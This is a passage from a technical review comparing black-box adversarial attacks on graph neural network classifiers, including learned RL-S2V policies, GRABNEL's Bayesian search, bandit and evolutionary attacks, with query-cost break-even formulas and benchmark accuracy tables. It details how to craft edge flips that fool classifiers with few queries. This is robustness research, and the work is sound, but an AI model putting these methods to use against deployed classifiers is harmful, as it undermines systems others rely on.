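If the attacker sees only labels, a greedy method cannot rank edge flips until a single flip changes the prediction. A Q-function can still rank them as long as some complete attempts succeeded during training.

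## Learned attackers against greedy, evolutionary and random search

RL-S2V makes most of its queries during training, before the attack, while a search starts over for each graph or node. Which of the two works better depends on how many instances the attacker has, what feedback it gets, and whether the experiment counts the training queries.

### Comparing attackers on equal terms

A fair comparison gives both attackers the same access to the classifier, the same limit on edge flips, the same number of queries and the same allowed edits. A difference in any of these can decide the result. An attacker with gradients may beat one that sees only labels, even if it is no better at searching. DeepRobust's version of RL-S2V only deletes edges, so testing it against an attacker that can also add them would partly measure the benefit of adding edges.

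The query count should include queries made during training. An attacker that trains on a substitute model makes no queries to the target classifier, but it needs data to build the substitute, and edge flips that fool the substitute may not fool the target.

Ngo and colleagues also tune each classifier on validation data before attacking it, average the results over several random splits, and include targets with many edges as well as few. Tuning changed the error rate that one poisoning attack caused in a GIN by about 15 percentage points on average. The choice of targets also matters. Many earlier papers copied Nettack's selection, which can leave out well-connected nodes. In the benchmark's poisoning tests on undefended classifiers, the error rate for the best-connected nodes stayed between 5% and 28%.

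### When training pays for itself

Suppose training a policy costs $T$ queries and the policy then uses $q$ queries per instance, while a search uses $s$. For $n$ instances, the policy needs $T + nq$ queries and the search needs $ns$. If $s$ is larger than $q$ and both succeed equally often, the policy needs fewer queries once

$$n > \frac{T}{s - q}.$$

If $s$ is no larger than $q$, training never pays for itself.

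Sharma and colleagues trained RL-S2V for 100,000 steps per dataset to compare it with their own attack, which gives a rough guide to the size of $T$. They trained it against a substitute GCN, so training needed no queries to the target. If an attacker instead used one target query per training step and one more per attacked instance, the policy would have to attack 6,667 instances before it used fewer queries in total than a search that takes 16 per instance, such as testing every edge near a sparsely connected node. It would need 1,011 instances against a search that takes 100 queries, and 101 against one that takes 1,000.

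Sharma and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each budget from one to five flips. An attacker who did the same on the real target would incur $T$ five times, and would have to use each policy on enough instances to offset its training.

Success rates usually differ as well. If the policy succeeds on a share $p$ of instances and the search on a share $r$, the policy uses fewer queries per success once

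$$n > \frac{T}{ps/r - q}.$$

If training takes $T = 100{,}000$ queries and each instance then takes $q = 1$ query with the learned policy or $s = 100$ with search, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time must attack at least 2,041 instances to use fewer queries per success, including training, than a search that succeeds 80% of the time. The policy still fools the classifier on only half as many instances.

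### A Bayesian search that commits to one flip at a time

The Bayesian search by Wan and colleagues, called GRABNEL, is designed to keep $s$ small. Bayesian optimisation suits functions that are resource-intensive to evaluate. It fits a fast statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to choose the next query. GRABNEL needs confidence scores because its model predicts how far the strongest wrong class is ahead of the correct one. The model learns only how changes to one particular graph affect this lead, whereas Nettack's substitute imitates the classifier.

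GRABNEL describes each changed graph by counting local patterns. In the first round of counting, two nodes have the same pattern if they have the same label and their neighbours have the same labels. On the path a–b–c with identical node labels, two nodes have one neighbour and one node has two, so the counts are (2, 1). After the attacker adds a–c, all three nodes have two neighbours and the counts are (0, 3). A linear regression predicts the lead from these counts. It starts by assuming that most patterns have little effect, which helps when the attacker has few results to learn from.

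GRABNEL chooses its next query by expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best lead so far is −0.5. A flip that would certainly give −0.4 has an expected improvement of 0.1. Another flip is equally likely to give −1.0 or 0, so it averages only −0.5, but its expected improvement is 0.25. GRABNEL would try the second flip first. It finds candidates with a genetic search that evaluates up to 500 changed graphs on the regression model, which uses no queries, and then sends the best five to the classifier.

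GRABNEL runs in stages, one for each flip in the budget. In each stage, it tests single flips until one succeeds or it uses up that stage's share of the queries. If none succeeds, it keeps the best flip and starts the next stage from the changed graph.

This makes GRABNEL a greedy edit method that uses measured scores. In the earlier three-flip example, it would commit to flip a and miss the pair b and c. Wan and colleagues report that a later stage occasionally undoes an earlier flip, but this uses up another stage.

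Wan and colleagues compared GRABNEL with random flips, the genetic search from 2018 and a greedy gradient method with white-box access. The flip budget was again $0.03\,n^2$, and the attacker could make 40 queries per allowed flip, up to a total of 20,000. A graph of 40 nodes therefore allowed 48 flips and 1,920 queries. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy after each attack. Graphs in the COLLAB dataset are larger, with 74 nodes on average.

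| Attack | GCN, IMDB-M | GCN, PROTEINS | GCN, COLLAB | GIN, IMDB-M | GIN, PROTEINS | GIN, COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 48.9 | 70.5 | 80.8 |
| Random flips | 47.4 | 19.5 | 67.0 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 73.0 |
| Genetic search | 47.8 | 14.9 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 72.3 |
| Gradient method | 39.3 | 50.6 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 11.9 | 54.0 |
| GRABNEL | 45.2 | 10.8 | 35.4 | 38.2 | 10.7 | 57.3 |

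GRABNEL did more damage than random flips and the genetic search in all six cases. The gradient method beat GRABNEL in three of the six, but did much worse against the GCN on PROTEINS, where accuracy stayed at 50.6% after its attack. Both methods choose one flip at a time, so the gradient method probably failed there because its gradients were inaccurate rather than because it didn't plan ahead.

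Much of GRABNEL's strength on PROTEINS came from choosing flips in stages rather than from its statistical model. Wan and colleagues tested a version that chose its flips at random but still committed to the best one at each stage. It lowered the GCN's accuracy to 10.1%, slightly below GRABNEL's 10.8% and well below the 19.5% under ordinary random search. The model helped more on larger graphs and with smaller budgets. On COLLAB, whose graphs are larger, GRABNEL lowered the GCN's accuracy to 35.4%, while the random version lowered it to 49.8%. On PROTEINS with a budget of $0.001\,n^2$, which allows one flip in a graph of 40 nodes, GRABNEL lowered it to 52.6% and the random version to 60.5%.

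### GRABNEL against RL-S2V

Wan and colleagues also compared GRABNEL directly with RL-S2V when they repeated the component-counting test with one flip on graphs of 15–20 nodes. Before querying the classifier, they rejected any flip that changed the number of components. GRABNEL could make up to 100 queries per graph and random search up to 400.

GRABNEL lowered the classifier's accuracy the most, and it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than RL-S2V. Wan and colleagues counted the queries that RL-S2V made while training on part of the validation set. GRABNEL also took less time. It ran in 30 minutes to an hour without a graphics processor, while RL-S2V took about 1.5 hours with one and 12 hours without.

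The small graphs limit what this test can show about search. GRABNEL's limit of 100 queries covered at least half of the 105 to 190 possible flips, and random search with 400 draws would have at least an 88% chance of trying any given flip, even with repeats. The results show that training a policy is wasteful for a task this small, but they don't show how RL-S2V compares when the attacker can test only a tiny fraction of the possible flips.

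The query totals also depend on the number of graphs attacked. GRABNEL uses at most 100 queries per graph, so a learned attacker that used a million queries in training would have to attack at least 10,000 graphs before its total could be as low as GRABNEL's.

### Other tests of RL-S2V

*Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* compares its attack with RL-S2V under equal flip and query budgets. Its attack keeps a weight for every possible flip at the target node. In each round it shifts the weights in a random direction, makes the flips with the highest weights, queries the classifier and uses the resulting margin to update the weights. RL-S2V received a reward based on the same margin, so both attackers learned from confidence scores.

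With 50 queries per target and up to five flips on the citation networks, the bandit attack succeeded on more than 80% of targets, while RL-S2V succeeded on at most 80%. On whole-graph classification, with up to 15 flips, the bandit attack reached 60% and RL-S2V stayed below 53%. RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to match the bandit attack's success rate.

These counts may or may not include the queries used to train RL-S2V. If they do, the Q-network had very little experience to learn from, since 50 queries is far fewer than the 100,000 training steps that Sharma and colleagues used. If they don't, RL-S2V needed many more queries than the comparison suggests. Either way, the result favours the bandit attack when there are few targets, but gives little evidence about how it would compare with a policy trained once for thousands of targets.

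Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks*, tried to avoid training a new policy for each budget. Their method learns a ranking of all the edges an attacker could add to a graph. An attacker with a budget of $m$ takes the top $m$ edges, so changing the budget takes almost no extra computation. They report strong results compared with both RL-S2V and the gradient method GradArgmax.

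The comparison is uneven, however, because the three attackers need different information and don't all make the same kinds of edits. GradArgmax needs the classifier's gradients and can add or delete edges. The ranking method needs the node vectors that the classifier computes internally, and it only adds edges. RL-S2V needs neither, and in this comparison it also only adds edges. A fixed ranking also cannot always give the best flips for every budget. In the three-flip example, flip a lowers the lead most with a budget of one, but the best pair is b and c. No single ranking can put a first and also have b and c as its top two.

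No published test appears to compare Q-learning with Nettack or PRBCD under equal budgets and access. The best evidence on whether learned edits can beat established searches comes from a related problem, rewiring a network to improve its structure. Darvariu and colleagues describe work on this problem in which reinforcement learning beat greedy search, hill climbing, simulated annealing and an evolutionary algorithm. This shows that a policy can learn useful sequences of edge changes, but it is weak evidence about attacks, where the reward comes from a trained classifier and may be much less regular.

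### Evolving whole sets of flips

EvA, the evolutionary attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, keeps a population of candidate attacks, each a complete list of flips, instead of choosing flips one at a time. It scores every list by running the classifier on the changed graph, then combines parts of the better lists to make new ones. In the three-flip example, the lists (b, a) and (a, c) both fail, but joining the first entry of (b, a) to the second entry of (a, c) gives (b, c), which succeeds. In each round, EvA also replaces a few flips at random, concentrating these changes on nodes the classifier still gets right.

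In attacks on many nodes with a shared budget, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more, on average, than the best earlier attack. With a budget of 10% of the edges at the attacked nodes, EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy on CoraML from 81.1% to 42.0%, while PRBCD, the joint gradient attack, lowered it to 58.5%. EvA does not use gradients, so its advantage cannot come from better access to the model.

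Most of the improvement over a basic genetic search came from changing the objective. The basic version, similar to the genetic search from 2018, used cross-entropy loss as the score and made random replacements anywhere in the graph. It left the GCN with 76.9% accuracy at the same budget. Better replacements alone lowered accuracy to 68.8%, and scoring each list by the classifier's accuracy instead of cross-entropy alone lowered it to 48.3%. Both changes together lowered it to 42.0%. The basic version's weak results therefore come more from its design than from a general limit of evolutionary search.

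EvA also benefits from committing to flips in stages when the problem is large. On a citation network of 169,000 papers, Akhondzadeh and colleagues divided the target nodes into groups and attacked the groups in turn, keeping the flips from earlier groups. With a 10% budget, the GCN's accuracy fell to 47.6%, compared with 63.5% when EvA attacked all the nodes at once. Dividing the nodes also improved PRBCD, but it didn't help EvA on the much smaller CoraML.

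Attacks on a single node are closer to RL-S2V's task. Every failed attack on one node has the same accuracy, so EvA uses a smoothed version of the margin instead. EvA did worse than PRBCD with a budget of one flip but better with two or more. On CoraML with up to ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

Neither method is necessary for a single flip at the target, because an attacker can test every option. For larger budgets, the results are consistent with interactions between flips mattering. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that a greedy approach can find the best attack for budgets up to two, but this isn't guaranteed, since a greedy method with a budget of two fails on flips b and c even when its scores are exact.

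EvA's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. Its standard settings use 1,024 candidates over 500 rounds, or about 512,000 evaluations. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can combine many changed graphs into one large graph and evaluate them in a single pass. This made EvA's running time on PubMed comparable to PRBCD's. An outside attacker would still have to submit every candidate. For that attacker, a policy trained with 100,000 queries would use fewer queries than EvA from the first target onward, if it succeeded as often. When one run attacks 281 nodes together, a tenth of CoraML, EvA needs about 1,800 evaluations per node.

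### Greedy, gradient and random attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues' May 2026 benchmark compares seven attacks, none of which uses a learned policy. Nettack is the best-known greedy method among them. FGA follows gradients, and SGA does so on a small part of the graph around the target. PGD and PRBCD adjust many possible edge flips together. GOttack adds information about nodes' structural roles. L¹D-RND is a baseline that needs little computation. It picks nodes by their degree and features, then changes edges to them, without gradients or a substitute model.

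The table gives the percentage of target nodes that a GCN misclassified after one change, without retraining. Linked nodes usually belong to the same class in the first three datasets, but often don't in Squirrel and Chameleon, two networks of Wikipedia pages.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 21.9 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
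| FGA | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| PRBCD | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 58.0 |

No attack was best in every setting. On the citation networks, with budgets of two to five changes, Nettack had the highest error rate in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and budget. PRBCD was stronger against the GCN on Cora and Citeseer, but it used a GCN as its substitute model, and its advantage shrank against classifiers less similar to a GCN. On the two Wikipedia networks, Nettack almost completely failed against the GCN, while FGA had the best average rank across the classifiers.

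On the citation networks, the simple baseline was the weakest attack against undefended classifiers, but it caused the highest error rate in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended ones. A new attack, learned or not, therefore needs to be compared with a well-designed simple baseline, not only with completely random flips.

Most of the attacks did not scale to the network of 169,000 papers, where only L¹D-RND, PRBCD and SGA finished within 120 hours. With five changes, SGA made the GCN misclassify 58.7% of the targets, compared with 39.3% for PRBCD and 36.7% for the baseline. SGA focuses on a small region around the target, and a learned attacker such as RL-S2V could do the same to score fewer nodes.

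The benchmark's gray-box setting allows no queries to the target classifier. RL-S2V could be compared fairly with the other attacks if it were trained on a substitute classifier, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Training it on the target would give it information that the other attacks lack.

### Where a learned policy has an advantage

When the classifier returns only labels, GRABNEL and other greedy methods have no good basis for choosing which flip to keep after a failed stage. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that a genetic search for a single node is practically equivalent to random search if its score is only success or failure. They also discuss a label-only attack from 2021 that estimates gradients by making small changes, but it scales poorly to graphs with even a few thousand nodes.

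A learned policy can use what worked on other graphs. Suppose a graph of 50 nodes has 1,225 possible edge flips, two of which succeed. Testing flips in random order without repetition takes 409 queries on average to find one. If a trained policy always ranks a successful flip among its top ten, it needs at most ten queries. If training takes 100,000 queries, the policy would be expected to use fewer queries in total than random search after 251 such graphs. This assumes that training produces a policy this accurate, which becomes harder when random attempts rarely succeed.

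The other use of a learned attacker is in the restricted black-box setting, where the attacker cannot query the classifier about the instances it attacks. A search that needs feedback cannot run there, so the break-even formula doesn't apply. RL-S2V's 2018 results show that a learned policy can still work on instances similar to those it was trained on.

The main alternative is to attack a substitute model, as Nettack and *Blackknife* do, though *Blackknife* needs the true labels of the nodes it attacks. Wan and colleagues point out that Nettack's approach is hard to apply to whole-graph classification if the attacker has no training graphs or labels to build a substitute from.

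An attacker who can query the target about practice graphs can avoid that problem by training a substitute classifier on the target's answers, then running GRABNEL or an exhaustive search on the substitute. This would use the same practice queries as RL-S2V and, like RL-S2V, need none on the attacked graphs. The published comparisons with RL-S2V don't include such an attack, so it is unclear whether those queries are better used to train a policy or a substitute.
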